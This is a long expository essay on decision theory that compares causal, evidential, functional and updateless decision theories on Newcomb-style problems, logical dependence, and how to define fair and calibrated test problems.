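# Requirements for a decision theory that handles self-prediction and logical dependence

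## Decision theories, predictors and logical dependence

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options when it is unsure what each will lead to. A particular decision theory is a rule that takes the agent's beliefs, preferences and available options, and returns the option to choose. Rival theories agree on most everyday choices, but they disagree when somebody has forecast the agent's choice and acted on the forecast, when the agent can work out in advance what it is going to do, or when a single computation settles several choices at once. Philosophers have argued over such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. From about 2009, other writers, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, began to propose new theories for these cases. A requirement, or desideratum,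 is a property that people ask a good decision theory to have. Judging a new theory requires knowing which requirements are reasonable and how to tell when a theory fails them.

### Expected utility, acts and policies

An act is one of the options available to an agent at a given moment. An outcome is a way things might turn out, and its utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that its outcome occurs if the agent performs the act.

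Nearly all the difficulty is in interpreting the words "if the agent performs the act". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that he will either pass his exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he should therefore not study. He ignores the effect of studying on his chance of passing. If, for example, passing has a utility of 10, the effort of studying has a utility of −1, and studying raises the chance of passing from 50% to 90%, then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and not studying has 5. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that a table of acts against states of the world is safe to reason from only when the states are independent of the acts. Decision theorists disagree about what counts as independence.

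A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. "Take the umbrella if the sky is grey, leave it if the sky is blue" is a policy for two observations. If there is nothing to observe, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act.

A predictor is a person or process whose behaviour depends on a forecast of the agent's choice. Predictors can be fallible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of programmers who know an artificial agent's inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

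### Newcomb's problem

An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already forecast the choice. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she forecast one-boxing and left it empty if she forecast two-boxing. The contents can no longer change, and the agent knows all of this.

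| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the lower figure beats the upper one by $1,000. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing: whatever the predictor did, the agent who takes both boxes is $1,000 better off than if it had taken one. The opposing argument starts from her record. Let p be the probability that her forecast is right, assume that p is the same whichever choice the agent makes, and count utility in dollars. The expected payoffs, conditional on each choice, are

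- one-boxing: p × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher figure when 2,000,000 × p exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when p is above 0.5005. At exactly 50.05% both choices come to $500,500. So a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to set the two arguments against each other. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two sums: with $100,000 in box A it would be 55%. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a predictor who is right 99% of the time, which gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. (At one point they print $999,000 for the first figure. This is a slip, since 99% of a million is $990,000, the value they give elsewhere for the same choice.)

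The arithmetic gives the payoff an agent can expect on the news that it took one box, and a defender of two-boxing can accept every number in it and still disagree about what to do. The disagreement remains even if p is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Howard Sobel for the view that a one-boxer who is sure of the million would still have done better by taking both boxes. It also describes the usual reply to the complaint that two-boxers end up poor, which is that the problem rewards irrationality. On this view, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made, even though one-boxing itself remains irrational. Whether that reply works depends partly on whether the problem is fair, meaning that its payoffs depend on what the agent chooses or would choose and not on how it reaches the choice. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers,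 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one.

### Four choice rules

Four theories matter most for these cases. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the two standard theories in philosophy. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), and updateless decision theory (UDT) originated in Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Under all four, the agent should maximise expected utility. In the table, x is what the agent has observed, V is the utility of the outcome, E[V] is its expected value, and "do" marks a value that the agent sets directly in its model of the world.

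| Theory | What the agent chooses | How it supposes an option | What it ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | the act a with the highest E[V, given x and act = a] | it conditions its beliefs on the news that it performs a | acts |
| CDT | the act a with the highest E[V, given x and do(act = a)] | it sets the act to a and changes only what the act causes | acts |
| FDT | the act a with the highest E[V, given do(output of its decision function on x = a)] | it sets the function's output to a wherever anything computes or predicts that output | acts, or policies in its authors' preferred version |
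| UDT | the policy f with the highest sum of M(f, h) × U(h) over possible histories h, after which it performs f(x) | it supposes that its program carries out f and asks how the world would then run | policies |

In Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor, an EDT agent conditions on each choice in turn, calculates an expected $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and takes one box. One version of CDT uses Judea Pearl's causal graphs, which are diagrams of what causes what. The agent sets the node for its own act and recomputes only what is downstream of that node. The prediction is not downstream, so the agent's probability q that box B is full is the same for either act. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so the agent takes both boxes whatever the value of q. Another version, by David Lewis, averages over hypotheses about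 how the things an agent cares about depend causally on its acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the versions of CDT make equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold.

An FDT agent performs the same kind of surgery on a different node. Its diagram contains a variable for the output of its own decision function, with arrows to both the act and the prediction. Setting the output to "one box" changes both, so the agent calculates an expected value of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The EDT agent gets the same numbers, but it counts every correlation between its act and the world, while the FDT agent counts only those that run through what its function computes. The two therefore evaluate acts differently when a correlation has some other source.

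In UDT, Dai describes the agent as a program S and the universe as a larger program that calls S. To evaluate an output, the agent considers how the larger program would run if S returned that output. McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* sets out two versions. UDT1 receives an input and then ranks the possible outputs for that input. UDT1.1, the version in the table, ranks whole mappings from inputs to outputs before it looks at any input, picks the best, and then looks up the output for the input it receives. The function M in the formula, which Dai calls a "mathematical intuition", gives the probability that the world would run in a certain way if the program behaved in a certain way. Neither Dai nor McAllister specifies how M works. The entry *updateless decision theory* on LessWrong, the forum where Dai published the idea, summarizes UDT as the view that the best policy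 is the one that looks best when judged by the agent's prior beliefs.

Suppose one program runs in two rooms, receives its room number as input, and earns a prize only if the two outputs differ. Under the version that ranks individual outputs, the program needs a prediction of what it returns on input 2 before it can rank outputs for input 1, and the rule doesn't supply one. The version that ranks mappings from inputs to outputs avoids this problem because it can select a winning mapping directly, such as "A in room 1, B in room 2".

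The theories differ in two independent ways: whether the agent imagines taking an option as news, as a change to a physical act, or as a change to the output of a computation, and whether it ranks acts or policies. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant of CDT that ranks policies, a combination missing from the table, and a version of FDT that ranks policies is very similar to UDT. The theories share much of their remaining machinery. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a theorem of James Joyce, which derives expected utility from constraints on preference and belief, leaves open how an agent should think about the outcomes of acts it might perform, and they use FDT to fill that in. They also show that EDT, CDT and FDT agree whenever the act itself causes everything that correlates with it. A test that tells the three apart therefore needs something that correlates with the act without being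 its effect, usually a predictor.

### Logical dependence and logical omniscience

Two calculators sit on opposite sides of the globe, and somebody types 6288 + 1048 into each. Anyone who sees 7336 on the first display can be almost sure of the second, although no signal passes between them. The example comes from Yudkowsky and Soares. Now replace the calculators with two machines that run one decision program on one input. If the first machine returns "cooperate", so does the second, and someone who wonders what would happen if the program returned "defect" has to change both answers. This is logical dependence: a link between two events that holds because both follow from the same or related computations, whether or not one causes the other. (Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for a slightly wider notion that includes ordinary causal dependence.)

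The two machines need not run identical code for their outputs to be logically dependent. Dai mentions a second program that is written differently but always gives the same output as the first, and another that returns only the first bit of the first program's output. A human predictor's guess can also depend on the agent's choice, because she uses a mental model of the agent to predict it. Errors in that model weaken the dependence without removing it. A coincidental match does not create this dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, and the buyer in Paris had picked a green one instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

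Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators at opposite ends of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. The calculators still give matching answers, and it seems strained to call the link between them causal. Two calculators on Earth would be a weaker example, because the shared history behind their designs could be an indirect causal link.

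A harder problem is that an FDT agent needs a logical counterfactual to weigh an option it will not take. This is a supposition about what would follow if a computation gave an output that it does not in fact give. For a deterministic program, such an output is as impossible as a different sum for 6288 + 1048. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of this reasoning. Their formula works only when the agent is given a correct diagram of what depends on what, and they call deriving that diagram from observation perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Soares and Fallenstein raise a more practical worry about UDT. They question how an agent could recognise that its opponent runs the same algorithm if the opponent's code is in another programming language or has been deliberately obscured. When judging a candidate theory, it therefore matters a great deal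 whether the theory can find the dependence itself or must be given it as part of the example.

Probability theory is of limited help here because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. We might be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss we didn't see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even and we haven't done the calculation. We can resolve the first kind of uncertainty by observation and the second by thinking, but standard probability theory can represent only the first. This is because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit is in fact a 7, that claim is a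 truth of arithmetic and so follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

An agent's own decision can be a logical fact. If a deterministic agent knows its program and its input and is logically omniscient, it already knows what it will do, and every other act has probability zero. Conditional probabilities on an event of probability zero are undefined, so the EDT formula gives no value for those other acts, and the agent can't compare them. Soares and Fallenstein raise this objection to EDT and point out that the obvious fix, adding artificial uncertainty about the act, can introduce correlations unrelated to the choice. Less idealised agents may know their code without knowing what it returns. Dai states that the agent is not logically omniscient, treats mathematical uncertainty as an open problem, and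 uses an unexplained function M in place of a solution.

### Where the lists of requirements come from

The oldest explicit requirement is that a decision theory be self-recommending, meaning that it picks itself when the options are decision theories. The requirement rests on Brian Skyrms's 1982 claim that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision. Soares and Fallenstein take the term from Skyrms and from Christopher Meacham, who discussed it in 2010, and apply it to CDT. A CDT agent that expects somebody to copy it and set it against the copy has reason, by CDT's own standards, to give up CDT before the copying starts.

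The paper's goal is a formal definition of the best available choice, to be used as a standard for checking the decision procedures of advanced artificial agents. It proceeds by finding faults in existing theories. In its blackmail cases, an EDT agent pays to avoid bad news, and a CDT agent pays because the threat has already arrived. The paper derives two requirements from such faults, though it does not present them as a numbered list. The agent must rank policies, and it must take account of logical links as well as causal ones.

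Defenders of particular theories also argue from desirable properties, but they do not always mean the same thing by them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT endorses its own use and never assigns negative expected value to information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a 2024 result by Nielsen that only CDT respects the value of information. These claims appear to conflict, but most likely each side measures the value of information using its own way of supposing an act. If so, the requirement cannot decide between the theories until somebody states it in neutral terms.

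Benson-Tilsen's *Desiderata for decision theory* gives the longest list of requirements for choice, presented as a draft and a collection of current hypotheses. The list also covers reasoning, and many of its items concern engineering artificial agents. Eight items concern prediction, self-reference and dependence.

| Requirement | What it asks of the agent | A case that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal acts in fair problems | to do as well as any other policy would, where success depends only on the agent's acts | a comparison with rival policies in one environment |
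| No spurious counterfactuals | to hold no false belief about an option that survives only because the belief stops the agent from trying it | a $10 bill that the agent never takes because it wrongly expects harm |
| Logical dependence | to act as though it controls the parts of the world that run or reason about its own program | Newcomb's problem and the four puzzles described below |
| Coordination with itself | to carry out plans that need several copies, or its own later self | two copies that must meet at one of two coffee shops without communicating |
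| Cooperation | to carry out joint plans with agents willing to do their part | the Prisoner's Dilemma against a symmetric agent; bargaining |
| Invulnerability to adversaries | to lose as little as possible to agents that model it in order to exploit it | blackmail |
| Reflective stability | to have no incentive to change the way it selects beliefs and acts | an offer to bind itself in advance |
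| Accurate first-person counterfactuals | to be as correct as possible about what would follow from each act | no agreed test |

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see inside both boxes, and the predictor filled box B only if she forecast that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. On heads she asks the agent for $100, and on tails she pays it $10,000 if she forecasts that it would have paid on heads. In "agent simulates predictor", the agent has enough computing power to work out the forecast before it chooses. In the procrastination paradox, the agent must make sure a button gets pressed at some point, but at every moment it can leave the job to its later self.

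Benson-Tilsen regards logical dependence as a key open problem and treats coordination, cooperation and invulnerability as special cases of it. A good theory of counterfactuals might in turn handle logical dependence. Scoring a candidate out of eight would therefore be a mistake, because a single defect in how it reasons about what would happen if it took each possible action could show up in five or six rows. Benson-Tilsen would also judge agents relative to their time, memory and information, in particular kinds of environment, and either in practice or in the limit, so "passes" means little unless these are specified.

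The list in *Logical Induction* is the most carefully worked of them, although it concerns belief and hardly touches choice. It collects seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner uncertain about mathematics. Among them are that some program can compute its probabilities, that those probabilities become consistent in the limit, that they are well calibrated, and that no practical betting scheme can exploit them. Only two bear directly on decisions. The fifteenth is that the reasoner spends its effort efficiently on the claims that matter to a choice, and the sixteenth is that it gives sensible answers about impossible suppositions, which an FDT agent needs. The algorithm in the paper meets the first twelve. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it to meet just two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that the other ten follow. It fails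 the fifteenth, and they call its standing on the sixteenth interesting but unclear.

No algorithm could have met all seventeen requirements. The thirteenth, due to Haim Gaifman, is that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a universal claim should assign it a probability that approaches certainty. This requirement looks harmless by itself, as do computability and consistency in the limit, but a proof shows that no reasoner can satisfy all three.

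## Choosing the standard of success and the test problems

The first requirement taken from Benson-Tilsen's list is that an agent should do as well as any rival in a fair problem. Applying it means deciding what counts as doing well and which problems are fair, and neither is easy. For example, one-boxers and two-boxers agree that one-boxers usually win more money in Newcomb's problem, but they disagree about whether this is evidence that one-boxing is rational.

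### Acts, policies and kinds of agent

A test can evaluate an act, given what the agent believes when it chooses. It can also evaluate a policy, across everything the agent might have observed, or a kind of agent, defined by its decision theory, across everything that happens to agents of that kind.

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) treats decision theory as an experimental science and asks what the experimenter should vary. If the experimenter varies the act and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, including the prediction, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. If she instead varies the decision theory, lets the predictor examine each agent, and compares their winnings, agents whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to leave with $1,000,000 and the others with $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects, so a one-boxer can accept everything that defenders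 of CDT believe about causation and disagree with them only about what to vary.

The experiment's starting point also matters. An experiment on acts starts when the agent can act, while an experiment on theories starts when the agent could first adopt a theory. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can have caused the forecast. Greene holds that such a case tests whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's rationality.

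Demski draws a related distinction in *Coherent Care*, an essay sympathetic to UDT. On the advice view, a decision theorist is an ideal adviser who meets someone with given beliefs and options and tells them what to do. On the design view, the theorist builds a decision procedure, puts it into various situations and sees how well it does. The advice view leads naturally to judging acts, and the design view to judging policies or whole theories.

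### "Why ain'cha rich?" and the dominance argument

The best-known argument for one-boxing is named after a taunt that Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, attributes to one-boxers: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Its three premises are that one-boxers end up far richer on average than two-boxers, that the agent knows this before choosing, and that it is irrational to choose in a way that foreseeably leaves one poorer. If all three are true, two-boxing is irrational and CDT, which recommends it, is a bad guide.

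The case for two-boxing rests on dominance. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* states the underlying principle that you should not choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some alternative you can identify. A version of Newcomb's problem by James Joyce, quoted by Greene, makes this principle hard to reject. On Monday, a psychologist stops you in the street and offers you a $1,000 bill. Last Friday he put $1,000,000 into your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept it. Refusing the bill now will not change whether the money is in your account.

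The dominance argument assumes that the state is independent of the act. For causal decision theorists, this means only that the act must not cause the state. Evidential decision theorists also require that the act give no evidence about the state, and they reject the argument because the choice is good evidence about the deposit. Arif Ahmed, whose book Schwarz is discussing, argues that any reason for accepting the causal dominance principle for single choices is equally a reason for accepting it for sequences of choices, and he gives a case in which CDT violates the sequential version. Refuting the dominance argument would not refute two-boxing, however. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, offer counterexamples to the causal dominance principle but still favour taking both boxes, because they think rational choice is tied to maximising actual value.

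Lewis answers the taunt by saying that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. By the time they chose, there was no million to be had, because the "riches were reserved for the irrational". Counting 1,000 agents of each kind, facing a predictor who is right 99% of the time, illustrates his point.

| | 1,000 one-boxers | 1,000 two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Box B was full | 990 agents, $1,000,000 each | 10 agents, $1,001,000 each |
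| Box B was empty | 10 agents, $0 each | 990 agents, $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers who faced the same boxes, whether the opaque box was full or empty. They are poorer overall because most of them faced an empty one. Similarly, a hospital that admits the sickest patients can have the highest death rate in the city while treating every grade of illness better than its rivals. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* describes this as the difference between doing well because of one's opportunities and doing well because of one's decisions.

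A one-boxer can reply that the comparison with the hospital fails. Patients do not fall ill because of how the hospital will treat them, whereas an agent ends up in the upper or lower row because of how it will choose. Comparing agents only within a row leaves out the effect that the one-boxer wants to count. The two-boxer thinks it should be left out, since the agent can no longer do anything about it. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents this exchange as a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, who end up arguing about which comparison of long-run riches is fair.

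Both sides can also use the taunt. Wells constructs a different problem in which it counts against EDT, and argues that it is sound there. In *Richness and Rationality*, Bales argues that the original argument leaves the debate over CDT unresolved. That seems right, at least until the two sides agree on what they are judging.

The reply that the predictor rewards irrationality is usually traced to Lewis and to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). Greene points out that the reply is ambiguous. The predictor pays agents whom she expects to take one box. If one-boxing is irrational, she pays for something irrational, but she does not pay for irrationality as such. A predictor who did that would be running a very different experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares test the reply on "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the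 alphabet. A predictor who pays exactly the followers of this rule will make them rich, but nobody would count that in the rule's favour. However, we already know that the rule does badly nearly everywhere else, whereas the rationality of one-boxing is in dispute, so calling one-boxers irrational assumes the answer. The reply shows that a causal decision theorist can explain the figures without giving up CDT, but it gives nobody else a reason to adopt CDT.

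In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a published referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, Schwarz prefers to judge decision theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on that measure. For example, an agent who can see a million dollars in the box leaves with $1,001,000 if it follows CDT and $1,000,000 if it follows FDT. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, because fewer of them face the bad problems. He also accepts that he cannot prove his measure is better.

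He also warns in his report that a comparison of decision theories has to hold the agents' preferences fixed, or it may credit a theory with the effects of more altruistic preferences. Suppose two clones face a prisoner's dilemma. A CDT agent who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own will stay silent, just as an FDT agent would. An engineer could therefore get cooperation by changing what the agent wants and leaving its decision theory alone.

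### A decision problem as a function

Philosophers usually present a decision problem as a story told to somebody who is about to choose. Demski calls this a decision-point, which consists of a subjective state (the agent's beliefs and values) and a set of available acts. A decision procedure is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an act. Demski instead uses "decision problem" to mean a function, which may involve chance, that takes a decision procedure and returns a world and a utility. The world is a record of what happened, including what the agent did.

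The function can call the procedure on a decision-point and use the act that comes back. It cannot read the procedure's code. Written this way, Newcomb's problem with a 99% predictor runs as follows:

1. Call the procedure on the decision-point "one transparent box with $1,000, one opaque box" and note the act.
2. With probability 0.99 record that act as the forecast, and otherwise record the other act.
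3. Fill box B if the forecast is one-boxing.
4. Call the procedure on the same decision-point again, carry out the act it returns, and pay the agent.

Anyone can now insert CDT, EDT or a new candidate and calculate what happens. The story told to the agent appears only as the input in steps 1 and 4, and we can check whether it is true.

The definition is not neutral, though, because an experiment of this kind evaluates procedures rather than acts. The forecast comes from calling the procedure, so changing the procedure changes the contents of the box. A causal decision theorist can accept every number the experiment produces and still deny that those numbers are relevant to what to do in front of the boxes.

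### Which problems are fair

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no decision theory can outperform all others in every setting, so a requirement to do well everywhere would be impossible to meet. For example, a mind reader could pay $1,000,000 only to agents who follow EDT, leaving CDT and FDT agents with nothing. Schwarz imagines somebody who offers CDT agents great options and FDT agents only bad and worse ones. Greene compares such cases to a drug trial that reveals nothing about the drug because somebody poisons all the patients who receive the treatment and none who receive the placebo.

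Benson-Tilsen defines a fair problem as one in which success depends only on the agent's actions. Greene's similar condition, "theory-extensionality", requires that rewards and punishments make no essential reference to the theory an agent uses. Newcomb's problem meets both conditions, since the predictor pays anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. The problem in which a mind reader pays followers of EDT meets neither.

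Forbidding the problem from reading the agent's code is not enough to make it fair. A mind reader who can't look up which theory the agent runs could still call the procedure on Newcomb's problem, see whether it takes two boxes, and then pay or fine the agent in some unrelated transaction. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as unfair because it punishes behaviour in a different problem. Demski's definition permits calls on several decision-points unless one adds a rule against them. Banning all such calls would be too strict, because it would exclude a predictor who checks how the agent would respond to something it might see.

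A footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares gives a harder case. An experimenter keeps a copy of Fiona, an agent who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl, who follows CDT, might win. Yet the payoff depends only on what each player does. If the copy always picks the left-hand door, the game just rewards picking the right-hand door, which looks fair. The same setup works against any deterministic agent, so no deterministic agent can meet a literal requirement to match every rival wherever payoffs depend only on acts. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result with Carl's in a game where he has to act differently from a copy of himself. They admit that they have no general method for translating a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

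Schwarz's Procreation case raises the same difficulty as an objection to FDT. An agent is deciding whether to have a child and knows that doing so will make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having the child. A CDT agent in his place declines and lives well, so Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives in this case than CDT agents.

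His conclusion depends on the father following FDT whichever theory the son follows. In the function notation, the father is then a fixed part of the environment, like the copy of Fiona. If the function instead calls the procedure under test for both father and son, a CDT father declines to have a child, so his CDT son probably never exists. By the son's own preferences, the FDT family then does better. Neither version is obviously correct, but a tester has to say which one is in use because the choice reverses the result.

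Schwarz's general objection is that people can define fairness to suit their own theory. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Whether this is true varies with the meaning of "depends". If evidential dependence counts, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem itself fails the condition, since the payoff also depends on the contents of a box that the agent cannot influence. Schwarz allows that FDT may win many fair problems on some reading of "depends", but he finds that reading peculiar and tailored to FDT. The objection is strong against the claim that FDT wins all fair problems, but it has less force against excluding a problem that rewards people for belonging to a named school, since all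 parties can agree to exclude it.

Benson-Tilsen also extends the requirement to problems that penalise computation. These problems fail the original condition because two agents who give the same answer may earn different amounts if one takes longer. Under his extended version, an agent should earn as much as other agents do in any environment that is fair except for penalising the agent's use of time or memory. He regards the matter as mostly open. One obstacle is that, for any single question, there is an agent with the right answer built in, and no general reasoner can match it because it doesn't need to compute the answer. A sensible comparison therefore has to cover a class of questions. Greene sets aside the resources used in processing in idealised decision theory and treats them as part of the test conditions in non-idealised theory. A tester can choose either approach as long as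 every candidate gets the same treatment.

### Whether the agent's beliefs are true of it

Robert Nozick's original description of Newcomb's problem mentions only the agent's great confidence in the predictor. Greene notes that this confidence implies nothing about anyone's winnings. The familiar claim that one-boxers get rich depends on the confidence being justified. Greene therefore requires accurate beliefs in an idealised test, since we would not fault a flu treatment for failing to help patients who wrongly think they have flu.

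Putting a theory into a problem can make the problem's stated beliefs false. The standard example is the Smoking Lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares use against EDT. Smokers get lung cancer more often than nonsmokers, but only because a lesion causes both a love of smoking and the cancer. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. CDT recommends smoking because smoking cannot affect the lesion. EDT, in its simple form, treats smoking as evidence of the lesion and recommends abstaining.

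Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, including 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. A smoker then has an 89.2% chance of cancer and a non-smoker a 10.8% chance. An EDT agent who applies these figures to itself values smoking at $109,000 and abstaining at $892,000. Now suppose that a large group of people, half of whom have the lesion, all use the same deterministic procedure and face the same decision. They all smoke if the procedure is CDT and all abstain if it is EDT. Either way, half of them have the lesion, so their cancer rate is 50%, not the 89.2% expected for smokers or the 10.8% expected for non-smokers. The statistics are therefore false of people who choose in this way, even though they may be true of the general population.

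Demski makes this point about CDT: a CDT agent who knows what it is either can't believe the statistics or can't believe that they apply to itself. The arithmetic makes trouble for the usual criticism of EDT too. CDT's advice does not depend on the false figures, but EDT abstains only because of them. Suppose each EDT agent has a small chance of acting by accident, unconnected with the lesion. Those who smoke by accident will have the lesion half the time, so an agent with correct beliefs values smoking at $501,000 and abstaining at $500,000, and smokes. (If the lesion instead shows itself as an urge that the agent can feel, the agent already has the bad news before choosing. This is the starting point of the tickle defence.)

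Demski proposes two definitions of a calibrated problem, meaning one in which the agent's beliefs match what happens when that agent is placed in it. Both define calibration relative to a procedure. Under observation calibration, every call to the procedure comes with an observation, and the procedure keeps no memory between calls. Let P_D be the probabilities over worlds that result from running the problem with procedure D. The problem is observation-calibrated for D if, at each observation o that really occurs with positive probability under P_D, the agent's belief in any claim X equals P_D(X given o) and its utility estimates are accurate in the same sense.

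Under subjective-state calibration, the procedure receives a whole state of belief. Calibration depends on how often that state accompanies the truth across all the calls in a run, including those a predictor makes only to work out a forecast. The definition needs a rule for weighing several calls within one run, which raises disputed questions about how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. Demski regards this as a disadvantage.

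The two definitions give different results in Transparent Newcomb, where the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing B full. Greene traces the problem to Gibbard and Harper, and observes that CDT and EDT agents take both boxes and tend to end up poor. With a predictor that is 99% accurate, the four possible policies earn the following on average.

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average payoff |
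|---|---|---|
| leave the $1,000 | take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| leave the $1,000 | leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| take the $1,000 | take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| take the $1,000 | leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

Demski's agent sees a full box, but he then discusses the box as if it were empty and says UDT would still leave the small sum. Under his stated rule, however, the best policy takes the small sum when the large box is empty, as the first row shows. Leaving it would make sense if the predictor looked at how the agent responds to an empty box. Demski mentions such variants and thinks the differences rarely matter, but a tester who confused them could mark a correct answer wrong.

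Now suppose that the predictor is perfect and the agent follows CDT. The predictor forecasts that the agent would take both boxes if it saw that B was full, and therefore leaves B empty. The agent sees that B is empty and correctly believes it. The observation "B is full" has probability zero, so calibration doesn't constrain what the agent would believe after seeing it. This makes the problem observation-calibrated for CDT. It is also observation-calibrated for a one-boxer, who sees that B is full and correctly believes it. Demski takes this to support his intuition that Transparent Newcomb is a sound problem and the Smoking Lesion a defective one.

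Transparent Newcomb fails the test of subjective-state calibration because the predictor's forecast calls the CDT procedure in a state of certainty that B is full, when it is not. Demski repairs this by weakening the belief to "B appears to be full" and letting the agent assign a probability to existing only in the predictor's reasoning. An agent that updates on what it sees can then one-box without ranking policies, provided that it cares what happens to its real counterpart. If the agent would take both boxes, it sees a full box only in the forecast, where leaving the $1,000 would cause the real box to be filled. If it would leave the $1,000, it sees a full box once in the forecast and once in reality. Counting the two equally, a half chance of securing $1 million far outweighs a half chance of giving up $1,000.

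Observation calibration therefore admits the problems that favour UDT, while subjective-state calibration rewrites them so that theories which update on their evidence can handle them. Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general. Nearly every problem that meets the subjective-state definition can be recast to meet the observation definition, but recasting in the other direction doesn't appear to work. He accepts that the two may turn out to be equally expressive. Until somebody settles that, a defender of CDT can raise the same complaint about calibration that Schwarz raises about fairness.

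EDT needs special handling under observation calibration because a deterministic agent with accurate beliefs assigns probability zero to the acts it won't perform. Demski suggests either letting every act occur with a small probability, as in the smoking calculation above, or exempting beliefs about acts from the calibration condition.

David Lewis did not think calibration was a reasonable demand. In a passage of *Causal Decision Theory* that Demski quotes, he was willing to grant that a fully rational agent, which knows itself, never faces a Newcomb problem, but he still wanted to know what a partly rational agent should do. This question is natural on the advice view, because people who need advice are often wrong about themselves. On the design view, though, it is odd to build an agent with false beliefs about itself and then blame its decision theory for the result. Demski concedes that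 real agents can be badly mistaken and that learning does not always correct their mistakes. He thinks calibration should be replaced only by a proper account of what an agent can learn.

A problem that is miscalibrated for some theories can still reveal a fault in a theory for which it is calibrated, and it can be used to compare two theories if it is calibrated for both. When a theory makes the stated situation impossible, Demski usually counts this in the theory's favour, because the supposed mistake could never happen, but he allows for exceptions in which the impossibility reflects badly on the theory.

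### Whether act theories and policy theories compete

CDT and UDT may only appear to disagree. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill describes a version of CDT on which defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act, but the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. According to Demski, Daniel Herrmann has expressed a similar view in conversation, and Cole Wyeth treats the theories of actions, policies and agents as distinct fields. In *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023), Herrmann takes decision theory to describe how a rational agent reasons from her own perspective, which fits the theory of actions.

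One of Demski's two arguments against the reconciliation comes from the design view. If a decision problem is a function of the procedure, and we score procedures by their average result on it, then CDT and UDT are being tested on the same problem. In Transparent Newcomb, the procedure that leaves the $1,000 scores higher. The argument is correct if we accept this way of scoring, but MacAskill could reply that a theory of right acts does not score procedures by their averages.

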